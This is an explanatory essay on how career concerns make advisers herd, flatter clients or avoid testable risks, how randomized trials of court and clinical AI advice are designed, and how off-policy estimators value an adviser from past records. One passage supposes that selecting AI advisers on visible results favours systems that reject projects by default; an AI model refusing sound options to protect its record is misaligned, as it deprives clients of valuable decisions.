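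A company can't easily remove the incentive by promising a fixed wage. In *Sunflower Management and Capital Budgeting*, Boot, Milbourn and Thakor (2002) point out that such a promise would make advice honest but wouldn't last. An adviser whose reputation rose would leave unless the company paid more, and the company would want to dismiss an adviser whose reputation fell.

### Agreeing with an earlier adviser

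Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy each other and ignore their own information. In their model, two advisers speak in turn, first Clara and then David. Neither knows whether he or she is able. The crucial assumption is that able advisers see the same evidence, so two able advisers always agree, even when the evidence misleads them. Weak advisers' opinions are random.

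Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sets out a simple version in which profit and loss are equally likely. With the same 80% and 50% as before, and each adviser equally likely to be able or weak, a client who takes both opinions at face value would give David these reputations:

| | David turns out right | David turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| David agreed with Clara | 0.65 | 0.46 |
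| David disagreed with Clara | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Being wrong alone is by far the worst result for David. Two able advisers never disagree, so if he and the other adviser disagree, at least one of them is weak, and David's mistake suggests that he is the weak one. If both are wrong, they may be able advisers who had bad luck.

Suppose Clara has advised against the project and David's own evidence favours it. The two opinions are equally reliable, so they cancel out and David puts the chance of profit at 50%. If he reports his own evidence, he expects a reputation of 0.33, the average of 0.53 and 0.13. If he agrees with Clara, he expects 0.56. So he agrees with her, and a client who understands this learns nothing from him.

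Scharfstein and Stein thought that this required able advisers to make the same errors. If their errors were independent, David's reputation would depend only on whether he was right, and at even odds he would expect a reputation of 0.45 from either answer. But Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that this tie is a special case. Suppose everyone starts out thinking that the project has a 60% chance of profit. Clara recommends it, and David's evidence is unfavourable. Her recommendation and his evidence cancel out again, leaving the chance at 60%. David now expects a reputation of 0.48 if he recommends the project and 0.42 if he opposes it, so he hides his evidence even though his errors are unrelated to Clara's.

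This can cost the client money. Suppose the project would earn $1 million if it succeeded and lose $2 million if it failed. Based on Clara's advice alone, the chance of success is 74% and the expected gain is about $210,000. Adding David's evidence lowers the chance to 60%, which gives an expected loss of $200,000, but the client goes ahead because David kept quiet about it. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that if enough advisers speak in turn, herding is certain to start eventually, whatever everyone believed at the beginning.

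Agreeing with earlier advisers doesn't prove that an adviser is protecting his reputation, however. An adviser who cared only about the client's profit would also follow them once their combined evidence outweighed his own.

### Agreeing with the client

Advisers may also lean towards what the client already believes. Boot and colleagues call this *sunflower management*, after the flower that turns towards the sun. In their model, a vice president has an idea for a project and asks an analyst to check it. Able analysts always know whether the project is good, while weak analysts sometimes get it wrong.

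Suppose the vice president is 90% sure that the project is good, 45% of analysts are able and always right, and the rest are weak and wrong a quarter of the time. If everyone reported honestly, able analysts would reject 10% of such projects and weak ones 30%. A rejection would therefore lower the analyst's reputation, meaning the probability the vice president assigns to the analyst being able, from 0.45 to 0.21, while a recommendation to accept would raise it to 0.51.

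The analysts in this model know how able they are. Boot and colleagues prove that able analysts report honestly, but weak ones sometimes suppress evidence against a project the vice president strongly favours, or for one she strongly doubts. They can't do this every time, because then only able analysts would ever contradict her, and contradicting her would become the best way to look able. The distortion grows as her initial opinion gets stronger. Since asking an analyst also costs something, she should decide without advice when she is nearly certain.

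### Rejecting what nobody will test

In the example of Clara and David, everyone finds out whether the project would have made a profit, even if the client never builds it. Real clients usually don't find this out about projects they reject, which gives advisers another reason for caution.

Suppose a project has a 60% chance of success and would earn the client $1 million if it succeeds and lose $500,000 if it fails, so it is worth $400,000 on average. The adviser's reputation is 0.5, and will rise to 0.6 if the project succeeds or fall to 0.35 if it fails. The client dismisses any adviser whose reputation drops below 0.4. An adviser who recommends the project therefore has a 40% chance of losing the job, while one who advises against it has none. The adviser will advise against the project unless its success would bring a personal benefit worth at least two thirds as much as keeping the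 job.

The dismissal threshold does most of the work here. The adviser's expected reputation after recommending the project is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.35 = 0.5,$$

exactly what it was before. An adviser who cared only about average reputation would be indifferent. Even that adviser would turn down a slightly worse project, though. If clients expect a 60% chance of success but the adviser privately knows it is 55%, recommending the project lowers expected reputation to about 0.49, and a 55% chance could still be well worth taking for the client.

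The example assumes that the client infers nothing from the recommendation itself. Without that assumption, the conclusion can reverse. Suppose the client believes that able advisers reject 30% of projects and weak ones 50%, because able advisers find better projects. A rejection then lowers the adviser's reputation to 0.375 and leads to dismissal. A recommendation raises it to 0.58 before any result arrives, and a failure then lowers it only to 0.43, so recommending the project is now the safe choice.

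Milbourn, Shockley and Thakor (2001), in *Managerial career concerns and investments in information*, study a manager in this position, whose clients can see results only for accepted projects. The manager still accepts the right projects given the available evidence, but spends too much on evaluating them beforehand, because better evaluation changes the odds of a visible success or failure. Hidden results can therefore lead to too much study as well as to rejected projects. In an earlier version, *Managerial Career Concerns and Project Cycle Time in Capital Budgeting* (1998), a superior can see what the manager found out but not how much the manager spent to find it, and the company takes too long to develop products.

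Stopping a project may reveal that it has failed. *Experimenting with career concerns* describes managers who delay stopping for this reason, such as bankers who extend bad loans. The same adviser might then be too cautious about starting projects and too slow to end them.

Caution can also be statistically sound. Rasmusen (1992) argues that managers who seem overcautious may be correcting for regression to the mean, since a project that looks unusually profitable probably looks that way partly because of an error in the estimate. Suppose projects return 5% on average, an analyst estimates 12% for one of them, and half of the variation in estimates is error. The best guess for that project is then 8.5%, so a company that needs 10% should reject it. An outsider who saw only the 12% estimate would think the rejection too cautious.

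### When boldness looks able

Career concerns can also make advisers too bold. Chen (2015), in *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking*, notes that in Holmström's model, a manager who doesn't know his own ability invests too little in risky projects. Chen proves that a manager who privately knows her ability always invests too much. Able managers have less to fear from a project that tests their ability, so refusing one suggests that a manager is less able.

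Other economists have found similar results. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), Prendergast and Stole describe managers who want to look like fast learners. At first they exaggerate their own information, but later they become too conservative, because changing course would suggest they had been wrong. Levy's *Anti-herding and Strategic Consultation* (2004) finds that decision makers who care about their reputations contradict other people's recommendations too often, because relying on their own information signals ability.

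Competition can have the same effect. Suppose three forecasters predict whether a project will make a profit, and those who are right split a prize equally. Two have already predicted a profit, and the third thinks the chance of one is 60%. Predicting a profit would bring the third forecaster an expected 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 of the prize, while predicting a loss would bring 0.4, because the prize wouldn't be shared. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts in winner-take-all contests differ from each other too much.

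Career concerns can make advisers too timid or too bold, depending on what advisers know about their own ability, what clients infer from the advice, and whether rewards go to everyone who does well enough or only to the best. A client therefore can't correct for these concerns by always assuming that advisers are too timid.

### Evidence from analysts and AI systems

The best-known field evidence comes from stock analysts, who publish forecasts of companies' earnings. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000), Hong, Kubik and Solomon compared analysts' forecasts with their later careers. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts and, even controlling for accuracy, after bold forecasts that departed from the consensus. Consistent with this, inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus.

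This is stronger evidence than a finding that analysts make similar errors, which could mean they read the same news. It is still observational, so inexperienced analysts may have stayed close to the consensus partly because they had less information of their own. It also concerns only herding. Companies report their earnings whatever analysts forecast, so these data can't show whether advisers avoid options that would expose them to a test.

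No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether AI advisers become more cautious or conformist when developers train or select them on results. Theory gives some reason to expect this, because selection can favor cautious systems even without any career concerns. Suppose a company tests 100 AI advisers on projects with a 60% chance of success. Half recommend every project and half reject every project, and the company discards any adviser whose first recommended project fails. On average, it discards 20 of the 50 bold systems and none of the cautious ones, so cautious systems make up 62.5% of those left. An experiment could test for this effect by training otherwise identical systems with and without the results of rejected options.

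### Sealed advice and forecasts for rejected options

Clients can stop advisers from copying each other by asking for their opinions at the same time, in sealed envelopes. In the case of Clara and David, if David doesn't know what Clara has said and she reports honestly, he expects a reputation of 0.50 if he is honest and 0.36 if he lies. The correlation between able advisers now helps the client, because David's own evidence is his best clue to what Clara will say.

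Collecting recommendations in sealed envelopes doesn't help if both advisers know what the client wants to hear. The client also has to keep that preference private until both have submitted their advice, and they may guess it anyway. Boot and colleagues note that executives differ in how much they "tip their hand" before anyone has evaluated a project.

If the client asks for a forecast for every option, including the rejected ones, it can check the forecast for any rejected project that goes ahead after all. The client could ensure that some do by approving rejected projects at random. But a small chance of a test may not change a cautious adviser's mind. Suppose the adviser who rejects the project with a 60% chance of success would be dismissed if the client built it anyway and it succeeded. If the client builds 10% of rejected projects, rejecting this one carries a 6% risk of dismissal,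 compared with 40% for recommending it. The client would have to build two thirds of rejected projects to make the risks equal.

The decision score solves this for payments by giving ten times the weight to a result that is seen one time in ten. A dismissal can't be scaled up in this way, but the client can use the same weights to judge an adviser's average record over many decisions, rather than dismissing anyone over a single result.

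### Judging reasons as well as results

If clients can check the evidence behind a recommendation, an adviser with good evidence has less to fear from bad luck. Chen proves that when project quality is verifiable and the manager doesn't know her own ability, she reveals the quality and the company invests efficiently. If she does know her ability, she still takes too many risks. Milbourn and colleagues' results suggest that advisers may also do too much research so that they have good evidence to show.

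Reasons are also harder to judge than results. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* develops the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that demands for transparency make people hide their real reasons and invent others for public use. The paper is about experts who must justify themselves to the general public. An engineer who distrusts a wind site because of long experience might give the public a simpler reason that had nothing to do with the decision. Another engineer could judge the real reason, so clients who want honest reasons should probably have specialists review them.

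### Hiding the advice

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2002) shows that a client can sometimes get better advice by not looking at it. In the paper's example, the world is equally likely to have changed or stayed the same. Half of the advisers are good, which means they always notice a change but are right only half the time when nothing has changed. The other half are bad and always guess.

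Suppose the client sees both the advice and what happened, and expects the adviser to be honest. An adviser who correctly said "change" gets a reputation of 0.67, and one who missed a change gets 0, because only a bad adviser would miss it. If nothing changed, the adviser's reputation stays at 0.5 whatever they said. Saying "change" is therefore never worse for an adviser's reputation than saying otherwise, and is sometimes better, so every adviser says it and the advice is right only half the time. If the client sees only whether the decision turned out well, reputation rises to 0.6 after a success and falls to 0.33 after a failure. Advisers then do best by following their evidence, and the success rate rises from 50% to 62.5%.

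The problem arises only when one kind of advice looks much smarter than the other. It is also hard to hide advice from a company that must act on it. The idea fits investment funds better, since investors can see a fund's returns without knowing what it holds. Another drawback of disclosing holdings more often, according to *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009), is that fund managers with poor reputations could copy others more easily.

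Prat also finds that seeing the advice is more useful to clients when they are more likely to see its consequences. Falsely claiming to have spotted a change is riskier when the result will show that the claim was false. No result tests advice about options that nobody takes, so a client who judges advisers on that advice may encourage them to say whatever sounds clever.

Clients still need a record of the advice to evaluate it. One compromise is to let an outside analyst keep the record and report only average results to whoever renews the adviser's contract. The client may be tempted to look at the individual cases anyway, and Prat shows that this temptation is strongest when a promise not to look would help most.

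Even letting a client see the consequences of advice can make the advice worse. Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that it can encourage experts to choose whatever is most likely to be correct, which harms the client when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose a dam has a 10% chance of failing. Evacuating the valley would cost $1 million, and a failure without an evacuation would cost $50 million. An engineer who wants to be right will say the dam is safe and will be right 90% of the time, but the valley should evacuate because staying would cost $5 million on average. Whoever judges the engineer has to consider the cost of each error as well as the number of errors.

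## Testing advice in a randomized trial

An evaluator can find out whether advice helps, whatever the adviser's motives, by deciding at random when to provide it. Any difference in results too large to be due to chance must then come from the advice.

### Cases, decision makers or sites

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Dane County trial randomized cases. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff gave the judge a printout of the PSA's scores and recommendation only if the number was even. Prosecutors couldn't see the next number, so they couldn't steer a case into either group. The same judge decided the cases in both groups, so differences between judges couldn't distort the comparison.

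The weakness of this design is that a judge may learn from the advice in one case and use the lesson in the next. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, found signs of this at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's software sends clinicians' notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and shows a red alert if the model finds a serious problem. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. If Penda had switched the tool on and off between visits, clinicians would have carried their better habits into the visits without it, and the comparison would have understated the tool's benefit.

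In a later trial at Penda, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, therefore randomized clinicians. This has a cost, because one clinician's patients tend to have similar results and each extra patient adds less information. If each clinician sees $m$ patients and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the trial needs more patients by a factor of

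$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and increased the sample size by a factor of 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.006 between outcomes for patients of the same clinician. Their target of 9,000 patients would therefore provide as much information as 6,000 independent ones. Randomizing the 16 clinics instead would have kept clinicians in the same building from influencing each other, but with the same correlation within clinics, the 9,000 patients would have provided only as much information as about 2,200 independent ones.

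Advice can also affect who enters the trial again. Someone arrested a second time in Dane County gets a new case number. Jiang, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) point out in *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* that the PSA may influence the judge's first decision, which may influence whether the person is arrested again. People with a second arrest are then no longer comparable across the two groups, so earlier analyses used only first arrests.

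### Showing the advice or choosing the option

The evaluator can randomize which option the decision maker takes, or only whether the decision maker sees the advice. Randomizing the option produces outcomes for every option in comparable cases, and inverse probability weighting can use them to estimate the value of any policy. But some arrestees would then have to pay cash bail because of random assignment. Randomizing whether the judge sees the advice leaves the decision to the judge, so it is possible even where the law requires a human to decide.

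A trial that randomizes whether judges see advice measures the combined effect of the advice and how judges use it. If outcomes don't improve, the advice may have been no better than the judges' own opinions, or the judges may have ignored good advice or followed it in the wrong cases.

### Blinding and consent

Researchers can't hide advice from the person meant to use it, but they can hide it from everyone else. In the Penda trial, patients didn't know whether their clinician had the tool. Neither did the research assistants who phoned them 3 and 14 days later, or the physicians who decided whether treatment had failed. A patient who knew that a computer had approved a prescription might take the pills more consistently, and a physician who knew might be less likely to count a doubtful case as a failure.

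An alert might also help by making a clinician stop and think. To separate this effect from the quality of the advice, a trial could show the control group a standard reminder to recheck the notes. The Penda trial compared the tool only with ordinary care.

Withholding advice is easiest to justify while nobody knows whether the advice helps. A Harvard ethics board approved the Dane County trial. Agweyu and colleagues obtained written consent from clinicians and patients, and told patients that clinicians would be using an AI tool. Their trial excluded people who needed emergency care. An independent safety board reviewed its results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping it. Randomizing the option itself, rather than the advice, is harder to justify because each option has to be acceptable for everyone who might receive it.

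### Why these trials have to be large

Advice can affect results only by changing decisions. Suppose it changes 10% of them, and each change raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. The success rate then rises by only 0.1 × 20 = 2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_0$ to $p_1$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

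cases. For a rise from 50% to 52%, that is about 9,800 cases per group. If the advice changed every decision, the rise would be from 50% to 70%, and 90 cases per group would be enough. An effect one tenth as large needs roughly a hundred times as many cases.

An evaluator can reduce the dilution by first asking decision makers for a provisional choice, and then randomizing the advice only where it disagrees with that choice. Suppose the advice disagrees in 20% of cases and changes half of those decisions. The effect among the disagreements is then 10 points. Detecting it takes about 385 disagreements per group, or 3,850 cases in total instead of 19,600. However, stating a provisional choice may make people think harder or become more attached to it.

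### What happened in Dane County

Court staff randomized cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The outcomes were whether the defendant missed a court date, committed a new crime or committed a new violent crime. The table shows how often the judge departed from the PSA's recommendation.

| | PSA not shown (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
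|---|---|---|
| Both favoured a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both favoured cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA favoured cash bail, judge gave a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA favoured a signature bond, judge demanded cash bail | 89 | 70 |

Each group had 705 signature bonds, so the PSA seems to have had more effect on who got one than on how many people did.

Selective labels hide how often cash bail was needless, but the preliminary counts in Imai and colleagues still show how the judge's error rate for new crimes changed with the PSA. Without the PSA, 22.4% of all arrestees got a signature bond and committed a new crime, and 52.4% got one and did not. With the PSA, the figures were 21.3% and 53.1%. Erroneous signature bonds, given to people who then offended, fell by 1.1 percentage points, and correct ones rose by 0.7 points. Since the two groups should contain the same share of people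 who would commit no new crime on a signature bond, needless cash bail must have fallen by 0.7 points.

So the total error rate was a little under 2 points lower with the PSA. But the standard error of this simple comparison is 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of more than 5. Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated outcome data, adjusted for details of each case, and found no significant change in any of the three outcomes.

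This result is hard to interpret because the PSA raised agreement by only 5.6 points, which dilutes any effect on the error rate. If the PSA changed only those decisions, and 60% of the changes were improvements and 40% were mistakes, the error rate would fall by 1.1 points, which a trial of this size would probably not detect.

### Why the PSA alone gets only a range

No arrestee in the trial had their bail decided by the PSA alone. When the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation, both were right or both were wrong, so a comparison between them depends only on the cases in which they differed. They differed in 284 of the cases in which the judge didn't see the PSA.

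In 195 of these cases, the judge gave a signature bond against the PSA's recommendation, so the outcome is known. Suppose a quarter of these people, which is about the overall rate, committed a new crime. The judge would have been wrong about those 49 people and the PSA about the other 146, so the PSA would have made 97 more errors than the judge.

In the remaining 89 cases, the judge demanded cash, and nobody knows what would have happened on a signature bond. If none of the 89 people would have offended, the judge was wrong in all of these cases, and the PSA would have made 8 more errors than the judge overall. If all 89 would have offended, it would have made 186 more. The PSA's error rate would therefore have been between 1 and 20 percentage points higher than the judge's. Enrolling more people would make both ends of this range more precise but would not close the gap between them.

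For a rarer outcome, the range is further from zero. If only 5% of the 195 had committed a violent crime, the PSA's error rate would have been between 9 and 28 points higher. The other half of the trial, in which the judge saw the PSA, also helps to narrow the range. The judge demanded cash against the PSA's advice less often in that half, so the trial showed more about how people behave on the signature bonds the PSA recommends.

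Using the real outcomes, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have produced significantly more needless cash bail than the judge, and a significantly higher total error rate for violent crime. The judge did better than the PSA if one needless cash bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as one violent crime. No weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100, clearly favoured the PSA. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

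In all these comparisons, demanding cash from somebody who would offend either way counts as correct, even though it prevents nothing.

The small effect of showing the PSA fits the wider evidence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies of risk assessment in criminal courts and concludes that these tools, which judges often override, have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

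### Trials of advice from language models

Business and medical trials can often avoid selective labels, because researchers can measure a shop's revenues or a patient's recovery whatever advice the owner or patient followed. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month randomized trial of a business assistant based on GPT-4. The trial included 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, and its main outcomes were revenues and profits.

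The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no significant average effect. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The difference seems to come from which advice they chose to carry out, not from the questions they asked or the answers they received, so experts grading the answers would probably have missed it.

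At Penda, Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the GPT-4o tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, which is not a significant difference. Several authors work for OpenAI. The physicians judged care from notes that the tool had helped improve, so some of the apparent reduction in errors may reflect better notes.

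Agweyu and colleagues measured how the same kind of tool affected patient outcomes. Their trial included 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and the tool used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the other patients.

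After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). This corresponds to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. The largest clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in one group and 9% in the other.

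The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%, which is close to their estimate, would take about 32,000 patients under the same clustering assumptions, even if none were lost to follow-up. For rarer events such as deaths and hospital stays, they cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients.

Unused advice was again part of the problem. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 20% of the alerts, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in just 28% of cases.

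### From an old model to its successor

Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better and regard their result as a benchmark for its time. A better model could increase the average gain from each changed decision. If that gain rose from 20 to 30 points while the share of changed decisions stayed at 10%, the overall effect would rise from 2 to 3 points.

The share of changed decisions depends partly on things other than the model. Clinicians had to press a button to use an earlier version of Penda's tool, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the tool run automatically. It also found that a fast answer mattered more than the extra accuracy of slower reasoning models, because late advice arrives after the clinician has explained the plan to the patient. A more accurate but slower model could therefore help less.

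Researchers can still use the old Dane County cases to test a new model working alone, by running it on them and calculating a range for its error rate, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did with Llama 3. They would have to check that the model hadn't learned the outcomes in training, because the data have been public since 2023. But the old cases can't show how the judge would have reacted to the new model's advice.

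Penda could measure the effect of a new version by giving it to a random half of its clinicians while the rest kept the old one. But the difference between versions may be even smaller than the difference between advice and no advice. Detecting a rise in success from 52% to 53% would take about 39,000 cases per group, even if cases weren't clustered by clinician. A still newer model might be available before the trial ended.

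## Estimating an adviser's value from past decisions

A company can test a new adviser on past decisions instead of waiting for new cases. Statisticians call this *off-policy evaluation*, because the analyst uses data produced by one policy to estimate the value of another. The analyst gives the adviser the information the decision maker had in each past case and notes what it recommends. If the decision maker chose the same option, the outcome is in the records. Otherwise, the analyst has to estimate how the recommended option would have turned out.

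### Four estimators

Suppose the records cover $n$ cases. In case $i$, the decision maker knew $X_i$, took option $A_i$ and got the result $Y_i$. The adviser's policy is $\pi$, and $p$ is the probability that the decision maker chose a given option in the past.

One approach is to predict the missing results. The analyst fits a model $m(x, a)$ of the result that option $a$ brings in a case of kind $x$, and averages its predictions for the options the adviser would pick:

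$$\hat V_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \sum_a \pi(a \mid X_i)\, m(X_i, a).$$

Inverse probability weighting uses only results that somebody saw. Each case gets the weight $w_i = \pi(A_i \mid X_i) / p(A_i \mid X_i)$, and the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i w_i Y_i.$$

If the adviser makes one definite recommendation per case, the weight is $1/p$ when the decision maker took the recommended option and zero otherwise.

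These weights average one in the long run, but seldom exactly one in a particular data set. The *self-normalized* estimate corrects for this by dividing by their actual total:

$$\hat V_{\text{self-norm}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i Y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This adds a slight bias in small samples but usually reduces the overall error. It also keeps the estimate within the range of the observed results, whereas the plain version can produce a success rate above 100%.

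The *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model's predictions and uses the weights to correct the model's errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \Big[ \sum_a \pi(a \mid X_i)\, m(X_i, a) + w_i \big( Y_i - m(X_i, A_i) \big) \Big].$$

The doubly robust estimate is right in large samples if either the model or the choice probabilities are right. For example, correct probabilities can make up for a wrong model. Suppose a physician gave a drug to 500 of 1,000 mild patients and 100 of 1,000 severe ones. Of those treated, 80% of the mild patients and 40% of the severe ones recovered, so 60% of all patients would recover if everybody took the drug. The analyst's model ignores severity and predicts the overall rate among treated patients, 73%, for everyone. Among the treated patients, it predicts 33 recoveries too few for the mild group and 33 too many for the severe group. Because the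 physician treated half of the mild patients and a tenth of the severe ones, the first error is counted twice and the second ten times. The total correction is 67 − 333 = −267 recoveries among 2,000 patients, which lowers the estimate by 13 points, to 60%.

Now suppose the model is right, but the analyst wrongly thinks that the physician treated 30% of patients regardless of severity. The model's errors average zero within each group, so they still average zero after the wrong weights are applied, and the estimate stays at 60%.

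| | Both right | Wrong model | Wrong probabilities | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 60% | 73% | 60% | 73% |
| Weighting, plain or self-normalized | 60% | 60% | 73% | 73% |
| Doubly robust | 60% | 60% | 60% | 73% |

In practice, the outcome model and the weights are usually both a little wrong. The doubly robust estimate still helps, because its bias for each kind of case is the model's error multiplied by the proportional error in the weight. If the model is off by 10 points and the weight by 10%, the bias is one point. D'Amour calls the conditions for this kind of method particularly mild in randomized trials, partly because the analyst knows the choice probabilities.

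### The size of the error

Take 1,000 cases in which the decision maker picked option B at random 20% of the time, and B succeeded in 60% of those. That makes 200 cases with B and 120 successes. Each success has a weight of 5, so the estimated value of always choosing B is 120 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.60. The standard error of the weighted estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1{,}000} \left( \frac{0.6}{0.2} - 0.6^2 \right)} = 0.051,$$

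so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.70.

If the decision maker took B only 2% of the time, there would be about 20 cases with B, each success would have a weight of 50, and the standard error would be 0.17. The interval would run from 0.26 to 0.94, so an adviser who always recommends B could be much better or much worse than one whose choices succeed half the time.

Some of this error comes from chance variation in how often the decision maker took B. With 25 such cases instead of 20 and the same 60% success rate, the plain estimate would be 15 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.75, while the self-normalized estimate would still be 0.60. The standard error of the self-normalized estimate is about 0.035 when the decision maker took B 20% of the time and 0.11 when it was 2%.

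The *effective sample size* tells an analyst how many equally weighted cases would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With 20 cases of weight 50, the effective sample size is 1,000² / 50,000 = 20, and the other 980 records contribute nothing. Unequal weights reduce it further. The physician treated 600 patients, but the effective sample size is only 333 because the 100 severe patients have five times the weight of the others.

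Analysts often limit large weights by *clipping* them at some maximum. Suppose the decision maker took B 20% of the time in 950 of the 1,000 cases, but only 1% of the time in the other 50, unusual cases. B succeeds 60% of the time in both groups. A single success in an unusual case then has a weight of 100, and the standard error is 0.074. Capping the weights at 20 lowers the standard error to 0.051. But the unusual cases now count for a fifth of what they should, so the estimate averages 0.576 instead of 0.60. In this example, the cap still lowers the typical error from bias and chance together, from 0.074 to 0.057.

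With 100,000 cases, the unclipped estimate would be more accurate, because its standard error would be only 0.007 while the clipped estimate would still be 0.024 too low. Clipping the weights can only lower a plain weighted estimate of a success rate, and it lowers the estimate most for policies that often take options past decision makers avoided. Comparing advisers by their clipped estimates therefore favours those who agree with past practice.

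### Reasons nobody recorded

All four estimators assume that, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of option was unrelated to how well each option would have turned out. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, call this *unconfoundedness*. The assumption fails when decision makers act on an unrecorded factor that also affects the outcome.

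Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but half are strong and half are frail, which physicians can see in person. Treatment B is gentler, so physicians give it to 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the strong ones.

| | Recovered with A | Recovered with B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong patients | 320 of 400 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Frail patients | 40 of 100 (40%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| All patients | 360 of 500 (72%) | 290 of 500 (58%) |

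B is better by 10 points for both groups. An analyst who can't see frailty finds that physicians chose B half the time, gives every case the weight 2, and concludes that A is better by 14 points. An adviser who correctly recommends B for everyone would look much worse than one who always recommends A. The doubly robust estimate has the same error, since neither the outcome model nor the choice probabilities include frailty. Having ten times as many records would reduce the estimate's apparent uncertainty but wouldn't correct the error.

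If the records had included frailty, the weights for B would be 5 for strong patients and 1.25 for frail ones, giving the correct figure of 70%, compared with 60% for A. The error is therefore larger when decision makers are good at noticing things the records omit, as experienced physicians and judges may be.

### A test against an experiment

Researchers can measure this kind of error when a randomized trial has already estimated the effect. Robert LaLonde did so in 1986 with the National Supported Work programme, which gave up to 12 months of training to Americans with very poor job prospects. In the trial, training raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the randomized control group with people from two national surveys and applied the adjustment methods that economists used at the time. The resulting estimates varied widely, and many were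 large and negative.

The comparison was hard because the groups had such different earnings. In 1975, before the training, the men in the trial earned about $3,000 on average, while those in the two surveys earned $14,000 and $19,000. In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba reported much better results from using only survey members who resembled the trainees. They worked with a subset of the men in the trial, whose 1974 earnings were also available. The trial showed a gain of $1,794 for this subset.

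Imbens and Xu reanalyzed that subset with modern methods, including weighting and doubly robust estimation. Without adjustment, the trainees earned $8,497 less than the men in the larger survey. Every adjusted estimate was positive, and several were close to $1,794. With the smaller survey, the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420.

Imbens and Xu then restricted the comparison to men with counterparts in both groups, and the choice of method mattered much less. With the larger survey, the estimates centred on the trial's result for the same men, $1,911. With the smaller one, all the estimates were negative while the trial showed a gain of $306, though the samples were too small to rule out chance. Dropping cases to improve overlap also limits the answer to the people who remain, which here lowered the trial's own result from $1,794 to $306.

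A *placebo test* casts doubt even on the successful estimates. Training can't have affected what people earned before it began, so an analysis of 1975 earnings should find no effect. The randomized data passed this test, but every method that used survey members found a large negative "effect". The test isn't conclusive, because it can't adjust for 1975 earnings as the main analysis does. Still, Imbens and Xu warn that the close match with the larger survey may have given researchers false confidence. In LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks 1974 earnings, most of the modern estimates were negative too.

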